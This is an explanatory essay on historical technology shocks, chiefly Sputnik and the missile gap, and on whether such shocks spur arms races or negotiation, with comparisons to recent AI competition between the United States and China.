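# Technology shocks that triggered arms races rather than cooperation

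## The question, the terms and the main events

A technology shock is a sudden, public event that changes what a government believes about a technology or about a rival's command of it. The best known is the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. The launch changed what Americans believed about Soviet rockets, although the rockets were no more powerful than before. Rivals have responded to some shocks by building more weapons or spending heavily on research, and to others by negotiating. Sometimes they have done both.

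Sputnik belongs with the last group, though most people remember only the race. In the same months, President Dwight Eisenhower raised the standing of his committee of science advisers, which later argued for limits on nuclear testing, as Burr and Montford (2003) recount in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*. By 1 July 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc scientists were in Geneva working out how to detect secret nuclear tests, in the first serious technical talks between the two sides on a test ban. According to Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account from the CIA's files, the Soviet delegates pressed to have some of the detectors put on "sputniks". When does such a shock speed up competition, and when does it lead to talks?

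### The terms

An arms race is a competitive build-up of weapons in which each side's increases respond to the other's, as with British and German battleships before the First World War. Scholars who count arms races usually require more than rivalry. In a 1979 article, the political scientist Michael Wallace required abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more states at the same time, caused by the competition itself rather than by domestic politics. Scharre (2021) reports in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that Wallace put normal growth in military budgets at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 percent, sometimes 20 or 25. A budget doubles in about sixteen years at 4.5 percent growth and in just over three at 25 percent.

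A technology race is a competition to be first or best in a technology, military or civilian, so the term is broader than "arms race". The American and Soviet race to the Moon was one example. Falling behind can do a country serious harm even if nobody builds a weapon. Scharre points to the industrial revolution, when output per head more than doubled in Britain and Germany between 1830 and 1890 but grew by only 7 percent in Russia. Differences in military power later followed these differences in wealth.

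A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind, even if neither wants a fight. For example, Germany developed poison gas in the First World War partly because it feared French work on gas, and soldiers on both sides then suffered from a weapon that gave neither much advantage. Scharre, following the political scientist Charles Glaser, notes that making a rival less secure may simply deter it. The problem arises when the rival responds and both states end up no safer, or worse off.

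Securitization, finally, is the process by which leaders persuade an audience to treat an issue as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures.

Many scholars hesitate to call competition in artificial intelligence an arms race, mainly because AI is a general technology, closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a missile. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found broad agreement on this point, although scholars also accept that a wider technology race could contain an arms race in military AI. Scharre adds that military spending on AI is small. He cites an estimate of $5 billion for American military research on AI in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of the defence budget, and in an interview with Rodriguez he put AI's share at roughly 1 percent. This argument is weaker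 because the first figure is six years old and AI systems cannot be counted the way ships can.

Other writers still use the term "arms race" for AI. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) has a section headed "Military AI Arms Race". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that if the first state to build AI far beyond human ability could dominate the rest, that prospect alone might set off an arms race. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues more narrowly that if leaders come to think that large numbers of cheap autonomous weapons, such as drones, decide wars, each will feel pressure to out-produce the other. That would be an arms race by any definition. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, object even to the word "race", because AI, unlike the contest for the Moon, has no finish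 line. "Technology race" is still the safer name for the competition between the United States and China as a whole, with "arms race" kept for weapons.

### A rival's advance or a shared danger

In a shock of a rival's advance, people are alarmed because the other side has gained an ability. Sputnik was such a shock for Americans, and so was R1, the AI model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Within days Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, was repeating the phrase "Sputnik moment" on the Senate floor, as Liu and Widder (2026) recall in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*.

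A shock of a shared danger is alarming because the harm could reach both sides. The clearest example is Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen-bomb test in the Pacific in 1954. It had the force of about a thousand Hiroshima bombs, and its fallout landed on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, one of whom died. Fallout also endangered the countries doing the testing. Burr and Montford cite a tentative 2001 finding by American health agencies that the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

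Many technology shocks create reasons both to race and to cooperate. The Bravo nuclear test exposed the danger of fallout, but it also demonstrated a fifteen-megaton American weapon, and Americans disagreed about which mattered more. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, played down the fallout and wanted more tests to stay ahead of the Soviet Union. Adlai Stevenson, twice the Democratic candidate for president, called for a ban on such tests.

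In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) warned of severe harm to economies and public safety if such abilities spread to people who would not use them safely. On the same page, Anthropic wrote that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI. Someone worried about the spread of these abilities might want talks with China, while someone worried about losing the lead might want to outspend it. Yang (2026) presented this choice in the title of an opinion piece, *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*.

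This makes the two types awkward to use as evidence. If a historian labels Bravo a shared danger because a test-ban treaty eventually followed, the claim that shared dangers lead to treaties is true by definition. Historians have to base the label on what people could see at the time, before looking at the response. Where people at the time disagreed, the label should be "both".

### The events

Seven events come up again and again in arguments about technology shocks.

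- February 1906: Britain launches HMS *Dreadnought*, a fast battleship with ten 12-inch guns that makes every other battleship obsolete.
- August 1949: the Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb and ends the American monopoly.
- March 1954: the Castle Bravo test spreads fallout across part of the Pacific.
- October 1957: the Soviet Union launches Sputnik.
- March 2016 and May 2017: AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI company DeepMind, beats Lee Sedol of South Korea and then Ke Jie of China at the board game Go.
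- January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run it, which performs close to the best American systems.
- April 2026: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and withholds it from general release.

### Three questions for every case

Each shock raises three questions: did effort rise afterwards, would it have risen anyway, and did the shock displace, delay or start talks between the rivals? The *Dreadnought* is a good case to practise on because the usual answer, that the ship started an arms race, is familiar. It appears in the title of the BBC's *How the Dreadnought sparked the 20th Century's first arms race*.

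"Effort" here means such things as ships, budgets, staff and laws, but not speeches. It certainly rose. 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, dates a new naval race between Britain and Germany from 1906. By the outbreak of war, Britain had twenty-nine battleships and battlecruisers of the new kind and Germany had seventeen. Including those still under construction, the totals were forty-five and twenty-six.

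The second question is about the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the shock, and the answer weakens the familiar story that the *Dreadnought* started the race. The British admirals knew that the American, Italian and Japanese navies were already planning battleships armed only with big guns, and an Italian engineer, Vittorio Cuniberti, had publicised the idea in 1903. *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (1914-1918-online, 2015) describes how Germany committed itself to a large fleet aimed at Britain in its Navy Bills of 1898 and 1900. Ships like the *Dreadnought* would probably have arrived within a few years, and the two countries were already rivals at sea. The launch did wipe out Britain's lead in older battleships, because it made every navy's older battleships outdated.

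Britain and Germany tried repeatedly to agree on naval limits, including during a visit to Berlin by the British war minister, Richard Haldane, in February 1912. The talks failed because neither side would accept a disadvantage and because Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German naval programme, could block any deal, and the race continued. Talks and competition also overlapped in 1958, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to open test-ban negotiations on 31 October and then all fitted in last-minute tests beforehand. Whether talks began is therefore a separate question from whether competition slowed. Eisenhower made this distinction when he offered the negotiations, saying in his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958) that a halt to testing was not in itself disarmament.

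A build-up that follows a technology shock was often already under way, and the most common mistake in this subject is to assume that the shock caused it. In 2024, before DeepSeek released its R1 model, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, to reach human-level AI first. President Trump cancelled his predecessor's safety-reporting rules for AI companies on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1 and a week before the stock market fell in response. These dates make it hard to credit DeepSeek with all of Washington's later AI policy.

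Sometimes the shock and the response have the same cause. The rocket that carried Sputnik was a modified long-range missile, a product of the arms race that Sputnik is supposed to have begun. Officials also often have a plan already prepared, and a shock gives them the votes to pass it. The plan then looks like a response to the shock, but the shock affected the programme's timing and size more than its existence.

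It is just as easy to wrongly credit a technology shock with causing cooperation. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September 2026, five months after the Mythos announcement, the two countries agreed to hold what the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". They also extended a trade truce at the same summit, so a general thaw in relations might explain the dialogue without Mythos. Sputnik is not the obvious cause of the Geneva talks either, because the Soviet government had been asking for a test ban since the mid-1950s. In both cases, showing that the shock changed minds would require records of who argued for what and when.

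Relying on famous shocks creates a different problem, because people remember shocks for their consequences. France tested an atomic bomb in 1960, for example, but hardly anyone dates an arms race from it. Suppose ten of every hundred shocks lead to a build-up, and historians write about all ten but only five of the other ninety. Two-thirds of the shocks in their histories would then have led to a build-up, when the true rate is one in ten. The list of seven events above has this bias, although including Bravo biases it toward cooperation, because Bravo is famous partly for its connection to the 1963 test-ban treaty. A better sample would start from a list of technical advances compiled without looking at what came next, including those that no government answered.

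## Archives: what Sputnik changed in Washington, 1957–1960

To tell whether a shock changed minds, a historian needs papers that the decision-makers wrote before and after it, and there are plenty for Sputnik. General Andrew Goodpaster, Eisenhower's staff secretary, wrote up the president's meetings within days. The government has since declassified many of his notes, along with minutes of the National Security Council, where the president met his senior advisers on defence and foreign policy. The CIA has released another 59 documents on Sputnik and Soviet missiles. These papers show that officials were calmer than the newspapers of October 1957, though not as calm as Eisenhower claimed to be in public.

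### What the government knew

In December 1955 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union could orbit a simple satellite by 1958. A month later its scientific analysts thought that late 1956 or early 1957 was possible if Moscow spared no effort. A new estimate in March 1957 was that the Soviets could do it that year and would make a major effort to be first. Ryan and Keeley (2017), in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, reconstructed this sequence from the agency's files. They also found that in May 1957 Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, briefed Eisenhower on activity that a U-2 spy plane had photographed at a second Soviet missile site, from which Sputnik was later launched.

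Ryan and Keeley wrote for the CIA's journal and are keen to clear the agency of failure. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that the CIA knew the Soviet Union could launch a satellite in 1957 but did not know it would do so in October. A 1958 CIA review conceded that "we had not predicted that the Soviets would launch a satellite." The agency had also told only a few senior members of Congress, so most politicians were as surprised as the public.

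In May 1955 the National Security Council noted that the first country to launch a satellite would gain considerable prestige. That same month Nelson Rockefeller, then an assistant to Eisenhower, called it "a race that we cannot afford to lose". Eisenhower approved a satellite programme but did not treat it as a race. His administration chose the Navy's Vanguard, a largely new rocket that would not be ready before 1958, over an Army proposal that used the existing Redstone missile and could have flown a year sooner. He wanted to keep military rockets secret and to keep the satellite from slowing work on missiles. He also wanted a harmless scientific satellite to establish the right of any country to fly over any other in space, which spy satellites would later need.

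### Three days in October

On 8 October, four days after the launch, Eisenhower asked Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, whether the Army really could have launched a satellite first. Quarles answered that the Army's Redstone rocket could have put one up a year or more earlier. *Sputnik and the Race for Space*, a chapter of the 2024 book *Eisenhower for Our Time*, supports his answer, reporting that in September 1956 an Army rocket built from the Redstone climbed 682 miles, after officials had warned its designer, Wernher von Braun, not to put a satellite in the nose cone.

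Later that day Detlev Bronk, president of the National Academy of Sciences, told Eisenhower's staff that the launch gave no reason to alter American research. "We cannot constantly change our program with every action by the Russians," he said. In private, though, Eisenhower was already hedging. According to NASA's monograph on its own origins, he asked the outgoing defense secretary, Charles Wilson, that same day to have the Army prepare a Jupiter-C, the rocket from the 1956 test, to launch a satellite. The order did not reach the Army's rocket team, or the public, until 8 November.

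The notes for 8 October also contain the best-known remark of the week, that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally". Sputnik had flown over almost every country on earth and no government had protested, so Washington had its precedent for free passage in space. Eisenhower immediately asked about a reconnaissance satellite. NASA attributes the remark to Quarles, while *Sputnik and the Race for Space* attributes it to Eisenhower. Quarles is the more likely source because he repeated the idea to the Council two days later, but both men held this view.

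The next day Eisenhower insisted to the press that the satellite programme had never been a race, put annual spending on military research and development at $5.2 billion, and said that Sputnik did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota". Some of his answers in the transcript, published in the American Presidency Project's *The President's News Conference* (1957), seem at odds with the private notes. When a reporter asked whether satellites mattered for watching other countries, Eisenhower said "not at this time", although he had raised that use with his advisers the day before. Another reporter asked if he had known that a launch was imminent, and he said no. He added that he was unsure whether anyone had ever officially told him the Soviets were working on a satellite, although the CIA had briefed his National Security Council on the subject in January.

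Minutes of the National Security Council (1957) for 10 October record Allen Dulles reporting that the launch was no surprise. Quarles agreed that American estimates had always allowed for a Soviet satellite, but added that Soviet rocketry was "even more advanced" than Washington had believed. The government had therefore learned something modestly alarming about Soviet rockets from Sputnik.

The council then split over what to do, though nobody proposed a crash programme. Bronk feared a scramble "to accomplish everything before the Russians do". Arthur Larson, who ran the government's overseas information agency, hesitantly wondered whether the United States should plan to make the next breakthrough itself, perhaps a manned satellite or a flight to the Moon. Eisenhower replied that the country could not set up a vast programme in fields it knew nothing about and try to beat the Russians in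 each. He told everyone to say that there was a good plan and that they would stick to it, and the council formally noted his wish.

### From the second Sputnik to the education act

Eisenhower's plan lasted about a month. On 3 November the Soviet Union launched Sputnik II, which carried a dog and weighed 1,121 pounds, six times as much as Sputnik I. The rocket that launched it was powerful enough to send a warhead 5,000 miles. On 7 November Eisenhower announced in a broadcast from the Oval Office that James Killian, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, would be his science adviser, and that his committee of scientists would move into the White House. He also put one director in charge of missiles at the Pentagon to stop the armed services from fighting over them.

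On 25 November Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate and a likely candidate for president, opened hearings on the missile and satellite programmes. Vanguard's problems the next month strengthened his case. After a launch was postponed in early December, one participant in the National Security Council complained that the delay had made the country "the laughing-stock of the whole Free World". On 6 December the rocket blew up on its launchpad in front of the press. Johnson told his party in January that an "urgent race" for control of space had begun. Eisenhower had pointed out in October that satellites never had the top priority given to missiles, but the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* from January 1958 records that he wanted both Vanguard and the Jupiter-C in the highest group. The Army's Jupiter-C launched Explorer, the first American satellite,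 on the night of 31 January.

Three institutions came out of these months, and Sputnik mattered differently to each.

The Advanced Research Projects Agency, or ARPA, began as a way to curb rivalry between the military services. On 14 October 1957 Neil McElroy, the new secretary of defense, told Eisenhower that he wanted the Pentagon rather than the Army or Air Force to run work on shooting down missiles, as Goodpaster noted in the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957). By the end of the year McElroy was promising to put anti-missile and space work under a single manager, and in February 1958 he set up ARPA and gave it all military space projects. He might well have tried something similar without Sputnik, but it was much easier when Congress was blaming rivalry between the services for the lost race.

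Of the three, NASA's creation most clearly depended on the shock of Sputnik. On 4 February 1958 Eisenhower still wanted to leave space to the Pentagon, telling Republican leaders, "I'd rather have a good Redstone than hit the moon." Meanwhile, senators were drafting bills to give space to the Atomic Energy Commission or a new department of science. Killian and the science advisers argued for a civilian agency built on the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, which had done flight research since 1915. Eisenhower accepted the idea on 5 March, sent it to Congress on 2 April and signed the law on 29 July. To speed the bill, he gave in to Johnson on a Space Council he had not wanted.

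The National Defense Education Act, which paid for science, mathematics and language teaching, had the longest history before Sputnik. Physics Today's *The impact of Sputnik on education* (2007) notes that Americans had been arguing about school reform for most of a decade. Eisenhower had earlier asked Congress for money to build classrooms, but fights over desegregation had held up his bills. Marion Folsom, his secretary for health and education, later recalled that the two of them had decided to turn to mathematics and science teaching before Sputnik flew. Folsom had an interest in remembering it that way, but a programme on this scale, presented to Congress on 27 January 1958, would have been hard to invent in the sixteen weeks after the launch. The request was for $1.6 billion over four years. The House cut 10,000 scholarships a year and moved the $120 million for them into student loans.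 This suited Eisenhower, whose main worry throughout was that Congress would spend more, and he signed the act on 2 September.

### The money

Missile spending had risen sharply well before the launch. The United States spent $3 million on missiles in 1953, Eisenhower's first year in office, and $1.4 billion in 1957. By October 1957 the Air Force was developing two intercontinental missiles, Atlas and Titan, the Air Force and Army each had a medium-range missile, and the Navy was working on Polaris, a submarine-launched missile. After Sputnik, McElroy proposed speeding up several of these programs. On 11 November, the State Department record shows, he asked for $150 million more for medium-range missiles, $385 million more for Polaris, and $200 million to spread out bombers and get them airborne faster.

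Eisenhower had set a guideline of $38 billion for defence in fiscal 1959, but he told McElroy on 14 October that he had never meant it as a rigid ceiling. On 5 December they settled on $1.26 billion extra for the current year and $38.8 billion for the next. According to Goodpaster's note of that conversation, which the State Department has published, Eisenhower said he was thinking hard about which figure would "create confidence". He thought that about two-thirds of the supplementary money was "more to stabilize public opinion than to meet the real need", and McElroy agreed. If he meant the $1.26 billion, he thought roughly $840 million of it was mainly to reassure the public.

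Eisenhower rejected most of the extra military spending proposed to him. A panel on civil defence, the Gaither committee, wanted another $3–5 billion a year. In March 1958 the services asked for another $10 billion, and Eisenhower told Killian that he found it hard to keep confidence in service chiefs who produced such proposals. According to the State Department's record of the meeting, the Pentagon had already cut the list to $1.648 billion, and the largest item left was $456 million for B-52 bombers and their tankers. Even so, new spending authority for fiscal 1959 rose from $38.8 billion in the December plan to $41.8 billion by the time officials drew up the next budget, according to a later State Department memorandum. Maurice Stans, the budget director, then tried to hold defence near $40 billion, and told Eisenhower in December 1958 that he could still balance the budget at $40.8 billion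 (Stans 1958, *Memorandum From Stans to Persons*).

The table shows what the government paid out, in billions of dollars not adjusted for inflation. The defence and NASA figures follow the White House budget office's historical tables, and the research figures the National Science Foundation's series. A fiscal year then ran from July to June, so fiscal 1957 ended three months before Sputnik.

| Fiscal year | National defence | All federal research and development | NASA and its predecessor |
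| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1956 | 42.5 | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| 1957 | 45.4 | 4.5 | 0.1 |
| 1958 | 46.8 | 5.0 | 0.1 |
| 1959 | 49.0 | 5.8 | 0.1 |
| 1960 | 48.1 | 7.7 | 0.4 |
| 1961 | 49.6 | 9.3 | 0.7 |
| 1962 | 52.3 | 10.4 | 1.3 |

Defence spending rose by 6 percent between fiscal 1957 and 1960, or about 2 percent a year. That is less than Wallace counted as normal growth, let alone an arms race, and inflation would account for most of it. Research spending grew by more than 70 percent in the same three years and kept growing under John F. Kennedy, but it had also grown by about 30 percent in the last year before Sputnik. The shock probably sustained this rapid growth and directed some of it to space. The totals cannot show how long the growth would have lasted without Sputnik.

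### Was Eisenhower right?

Most historians now think Eisenhower's restraint was sound, because the United States was not appreciably behind in missiles. Robert Divine, whose book *The Sputnik Challenge* is the standard statement of this view, judged that Eisenhower's refusal to support "hasty or extreme measures" had "proved fully justified". Divine also thought Eisenhower failed a crucial test of leadership by not convincing Americans that all was well. NASA's monograph calls his failure to appreciate the psychological side of Sputnik's launch his greatest error.

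Yanek Mieczkowski, a more recent historian, disputes part of the charge that Eisenhower misread the reaction to Sputnik. He argues that most Americans did not panic and that politicians and journalists created the crisis, with some help from the defence industry and scientists seeking grants. Polls from the time give him some support. If he is right, Eisenhower misread Congress and the press more than the public. But Congress and the press could force him to spend more, so the public's calm would not have reduced the budget much.

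The two halves of Divine's verdict are connected, because Eisenhower spent money he thought unnecessary after failing to persuade people that he was right. He also kept his best evidence secret. U-2 photographs showed that the Soviet Union was still testing its long-range missiles and had made no preparations to deploy them. Allen Dulles advised Eisenhower to tell the public that such flights were possible, but Eisenhower refused in order to protect them. That decision was defensible, though he knew it would lose him the argument. He had less excuse for being surprised by the reaction to Sputnik, since his own advisers had warned him in 1955 about prestige.

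Shanahan (2014), in *Eisenhower's Parallel Track*, argues that Eisenhower's space policy was not a reaction to Sputnik at all. If so, his response to the launch is a poor basis for judging him. The record supports this argument well for military space, since Eisenhower wanted reconnaissance satellites both before and after Sputnik. On 7 February 1958, Killian and Edwin Land, the inventor of the Polaroid camera, brought him a plan for a satellite that would circle the earth three times and eject a capsule of photographs (Eisenhower Library, *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, 1958). Shanahan's argument is much less convincing for NASA, which Eisenhower accepted only after four months of pressure.

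### The talks

Sputnik's first effect on diplomacy was bad. At the Council meeting of 10 October Christian Herter, standing in for the secretary of state, warned that the United States might find its disarmament position much harder to defend at the United Nations. Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, was less worried, because each side could still annihilate the other and diplomats were starting to remember this. Quarles reported that Moscow had offered to carry American instruments on one of its satellites. "Our disposition is to find a good reason to refuse," he said, because American instruments were better and the United States would give away more than it gained. Within a week of the launch, Sputnik had produced an offer of cooperation and the administration was ready to refuse it.

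Disarmament talks were in trouble before Sputnik. On 28 August 1957, according to the State Department, Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, were already working on a reply to a speech by the Soviet negotiator Valerian Zorin and to Moscow's announcement of a long-range missile test. The talks in London broke off in early September. Four efforts followed in 1958, and Sputnik did not affect them all in the same way.

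On 12 January 1958 Eisenhower wrote to the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, proposing that both countries use outer space only for peaceful purposes and stop testing missiles that passed through it. Western governments had suggested in August 1957, before Sputnik, that experts study how to check that objects sent through space were peaceful. Sputnik made the idea urgent, but also much less attractive to Moscow. The Soviet Union had just shown that it could reach the United States with a rocket, while American bombers could reach the Soviet Union from bases around its borders. Eisenhower was asking it to give up the rocket while the United States kept the bases. In March the Soviet government replied that any ban must cover the foreign bases as well, and no agreement followed. Sputnik hindered agreement because the Soviet Union had no reason to give up its new lead for so little in return.

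Free passage for satellites was the exception to the arms race. In 1957 the Soviet Union flew satellites over other countries without negotiating passage, and the United States chose not to object. The practice suited both governments, although Moscow later complained about American spy satellites for several years.

Sputnik contributed indirectly to the test-ban talks, but their main causes were older. The public had feared fallout since the Bravo test, and the Soviet Union had already proposed a ban. At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing, having just finished a large series of tests. In April Eisenhower proposed that experts from both sides study how to detect violations, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed. The experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August and concluded that about 170 land stations and ten ships could detect most explosions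 down to about five kilotons, a third of the force of the Hiroshima bomb. On 22 August Eisenhower offered to negotiate a treaty.

Sputnik changed who advised Eisenhower on nuclear testing. Until late 1957 he got most of his advice on the subject from Lewis Strauss and the weapons laboratories, who opposed a ban. In late October the physicist Isidor Rabi told him that the United States should stop testing while its warheads were still ahead. Rabi had been advising the government for years, but Sputnik gave the president a reason to listen to scientists, and he soon had a committee of them in the White House. By April 1958 that committee was telling him that a halt would favour the United States. Eisenhower could have heard the same case without Sputnik and might eventually have acted on it, but the satellite probably had a good deal to do with when he did.

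The moratorium on nuclear testing followed from the experts' conference rather than from Sputnik. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing after early November 1958, without a treaty or inspectors, and the pause lasted until the Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961. Judged by what governments did, it was the largest act of restraint in these years, and it overlapped with the acceleration of American missile programmes. Washington treated missiles and warheads as separate questions, with different advocates and budgets, so Sputnik could speed up missile work while warhead testing was paused.

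The conference on surprise attack is the nearest thing to a direct test of whether Sputnik could lead to cooperation. It addressed the fear, sharpened by Sputnik, that missiles would leave a country minutes to react. Five Western and five Eastern-bloc governments met in Geneva from 10 November to 18 December 1958 and agreed on nothing. The Western side wanted a technical discussion of inspection, such as which airfields and missile sites observers would need to watch. The Soviet side wanted to talk about reducing forces in Europe and keeping nuclear weapons out of Germany. William Foster, who led the American delegation, had helped direct the Gaither study a year earlier, so he came with a detailed list of threats. Sputnik helped bring the delegations to Geneva but may also have made inspection harder for Moscow to accept, since observers would have found far fewer missiles than Khrushchev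 claimed. Direct evidence for that motive would have to come from Soviet papers. The dispute between inspection and disarmament went back to the 1940s and would probably have prevented agreement anyway.

### What the files leave out

Nearly everything above rests on American documents. Their account of Soviet motives depends on the guesses of Allen Dulles, who told the Council that Moscow was aiming its propaganda at poorer countries, partly with the Middle East in mind. Coverage in the Soviet press suggests something less planned. *Pravda*, the party newspaper, gave the launch a modest notice on 5 October and filled its front page with it only the next day, after the Western reaction had come in. Khrushchev may have learned Sputnik's value from the American response. Calling what followed a "race" implies that the American build-up fed the Soviet one, but historians cannot say how far it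 did without the records of Khrushchev's own meetings.

American minutes have their own bias. Goodpaster wrote summaries, not transcripts, and the confusion over who said "good turn" shows how easily a summary can credit a phrase to the wrong person. Officials also spoke for effect, even in private. When Eisenhower told Republican leaders that there was no enemy on the Moon, he may have been exaggerating to keep them thrifty. His comment on the two-thirds deserves more trust because it was awkward for him and he made it to one colleague who already agreed. But it is still his own account of why he was spending the money, given in December 1957 to a defense secretary whose budget he wanted to keep down.

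## Archives: the missile gap and how a wrong estimate drove a build-up

Eisenhower had trouble calming the country after Sputnik partly because his own intelligence agencies were forecasting hundreds of Soviet missiles. The missile gap was the belief, common in the United States from 1957 to 1961, that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), or soon would be. Analysts expected the danger to peak in mid-1961, but the Soviet Union had only four ICBM launchers in service at that time.

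Much of the evidence comes from the CIA. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* collects about 200 documents, a once-secret history by the CIA analysts Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, and a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan. The Birds are retired CIA analysts, and the agency comes out of the story better than the Air Force. It partly deserves to, but its own forecasts were still more than ten times too high in June 1961.

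### From bombers to missiles

The missile forecast grew out of an earlier mistake about bombers. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 Bisons, a new bomber that might be able to reach the United States. Air Force analysts assumed that about twice as many existed, that the factory would speed up production, and that a second factory would open. By 1956 the National Intelligence Estimate, the American intelligence agencies' agreed forecast, allowed for 500 Soviet long-range bombers within four or five years. The predicted Soviet lead was called the "bomber gap".

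Edward Proctor, a CIA economist, doubted the Air Force's estimate of Soviet bomber production because of the numbers painted on the bombers' tails. His staff found numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none in between, so the factory was probably building in batches of five rather than the ten that the Air Force had assumed. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small. They still disagreed when the Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik in October.

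After the launches, everyone could agree that Moscow had chosen missiles over bombers. Kaplan infers that Air Force analysts changed the word "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the number 500, and the estimates make this plausible. In CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program*, dated 10 December 1957, the agencies expected the first ten Soviet ICBMs between mid-1958 and mid-1959, 100 about a year later, and 500 a year or two after that. They had previously expected the first ten in 1960 or 1961, according to CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles*. In a footnote, they conceded that they had picked 500 arbitrarily as the size of a "substantial" force.

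The 1958 estimate, reprinted in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, kept both round numbers and again described them as arbitrary. It reported "no direct evidence" of Soviet preparations to produce or deploy ICBMs. The numbers estimated what Soviet industry could do if it tried, but most people who heard them took them as a prediction.

### The Gaither report

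Eisenhower had asked the Gaither committee in the spring of 1957 to compare ways of protecting civilians from nuclear attack. More than ninety people worked on the study and concluded that the best protection was to secure the bombers of the Strategic Air Command, which would carry out any American counter-attack. The committee, officially the Security Resources Panel (1957), reported on 7 November that the threat might become "critical in 1959 or early 1960", by which time Soviet missiles might be able to destroy the bombers on the ground.

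The panel wanted to raise the first American ICBM force from 80 missiles to 600, and the first medium-range force from 60 to 240. These and other urgent measures would cost $19 billion over five years, and shelters and air defences another $25 billion. Spending on the whole programme would have peaked at $11.9 billion in 1961, nearly a third of the existing defence budget. Yet the panel complained that the country had "too few solid facts" about Soviet capabilities. It also thought that once the bombers were on alert, the United States could win a nuclear exchange even after a surprise attack, and that this "could be the best time to negotiate from strength".

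Eisenhower was sceptical when Gaither briefed him on 4 November. He answered that American forces were stronger than the panel suggested, that overseas bases spread them out, and that the real critical period was five years away. According to the State Department record, he disliked what he called "government by crisis". Three days later his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, objected to the shelters, arguing that the United States would lose its European allies if it protected Americans but not the British or French. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 343d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957) records Eisenhower's remark at the end of that meeting that it would be interesting to see how long the matter stayed secret. The *Washington Post* published the gist of the panel's report in December.

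The next summer, the columnist Joseph Alsop printed a forecast of 100 Soviet ICBMs to no American ones in 1959, 500 to 30 in 1960 and 2,000 to 130 in 1963, as quoted in *The Growing Missile Gap*, a magazine article of the time. His figures for 1959 and 1960 match the earliest dates in the estimate of December 1957, so he had probably seen it or spoken to someone who had. He presented the fastest build-up the analysts thought possible as the expected one.

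### The forecasts and the count

The table gives successive forecasts of how many Soviet ICBMs would be ready to fire in mid-1961, except the last figure, which is a September 1961 estimate of the force at that time. From February 1960, the agencies counted launchers instead of missiles. The figures come from Parkinson and Potter, the December 1957 estimate, and *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*, written in May 1961.

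| Date of estimate | CIA or majority | Air Force | Army and Navy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 1957 | up to 500 | up to 500 | up to 500 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | low end of the range |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | "a few" |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | higher | 10–25 |
| **Actually in service, mid-1961** | **4** | | |

Nobody had found a launcher outside the Soviet test range, so the forecasts depended largely on what each agency thought Moscow wanted. Major General James Walsh, the head of Air Force intelligence, thought the Soviet Union sought decisive superiority. Most of the other agencies thought it wanted enough missiles to deter an attack and perhaps to strike first. A large Soviet force was also the Air Force's best argument for a large force of its own. The Army and Navy made the most accurate estimates, but they competed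 with the Air Force for money, and other officials dismissed their figures as self-serving. The Navy also had a poor record, since its head of intelligence had for years refused to believe that the Soviets had tested an atomic bomb.

The best clue was the number of test flights. In the summer of 1958 Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which built the American Atlas ICBM, told Allen Dulles that the Soviets must have tested far more than the six ICBMs the CIA had counted. Convair thought a missile needed at least twenty tests, so six were too few for the Soviets to have the forecast 100 missiles by 1959 or 1960. Lanphier was right that the two figures conflicted, but the count was correct and the forecast was wrong. The CIA took more than a year to accept this. In August 1959 its outside advisers found that the Soviets had made only 25 tests, when they had expected 30 to 40, and decided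 that the programme was "deliberate" and not a crash effort.

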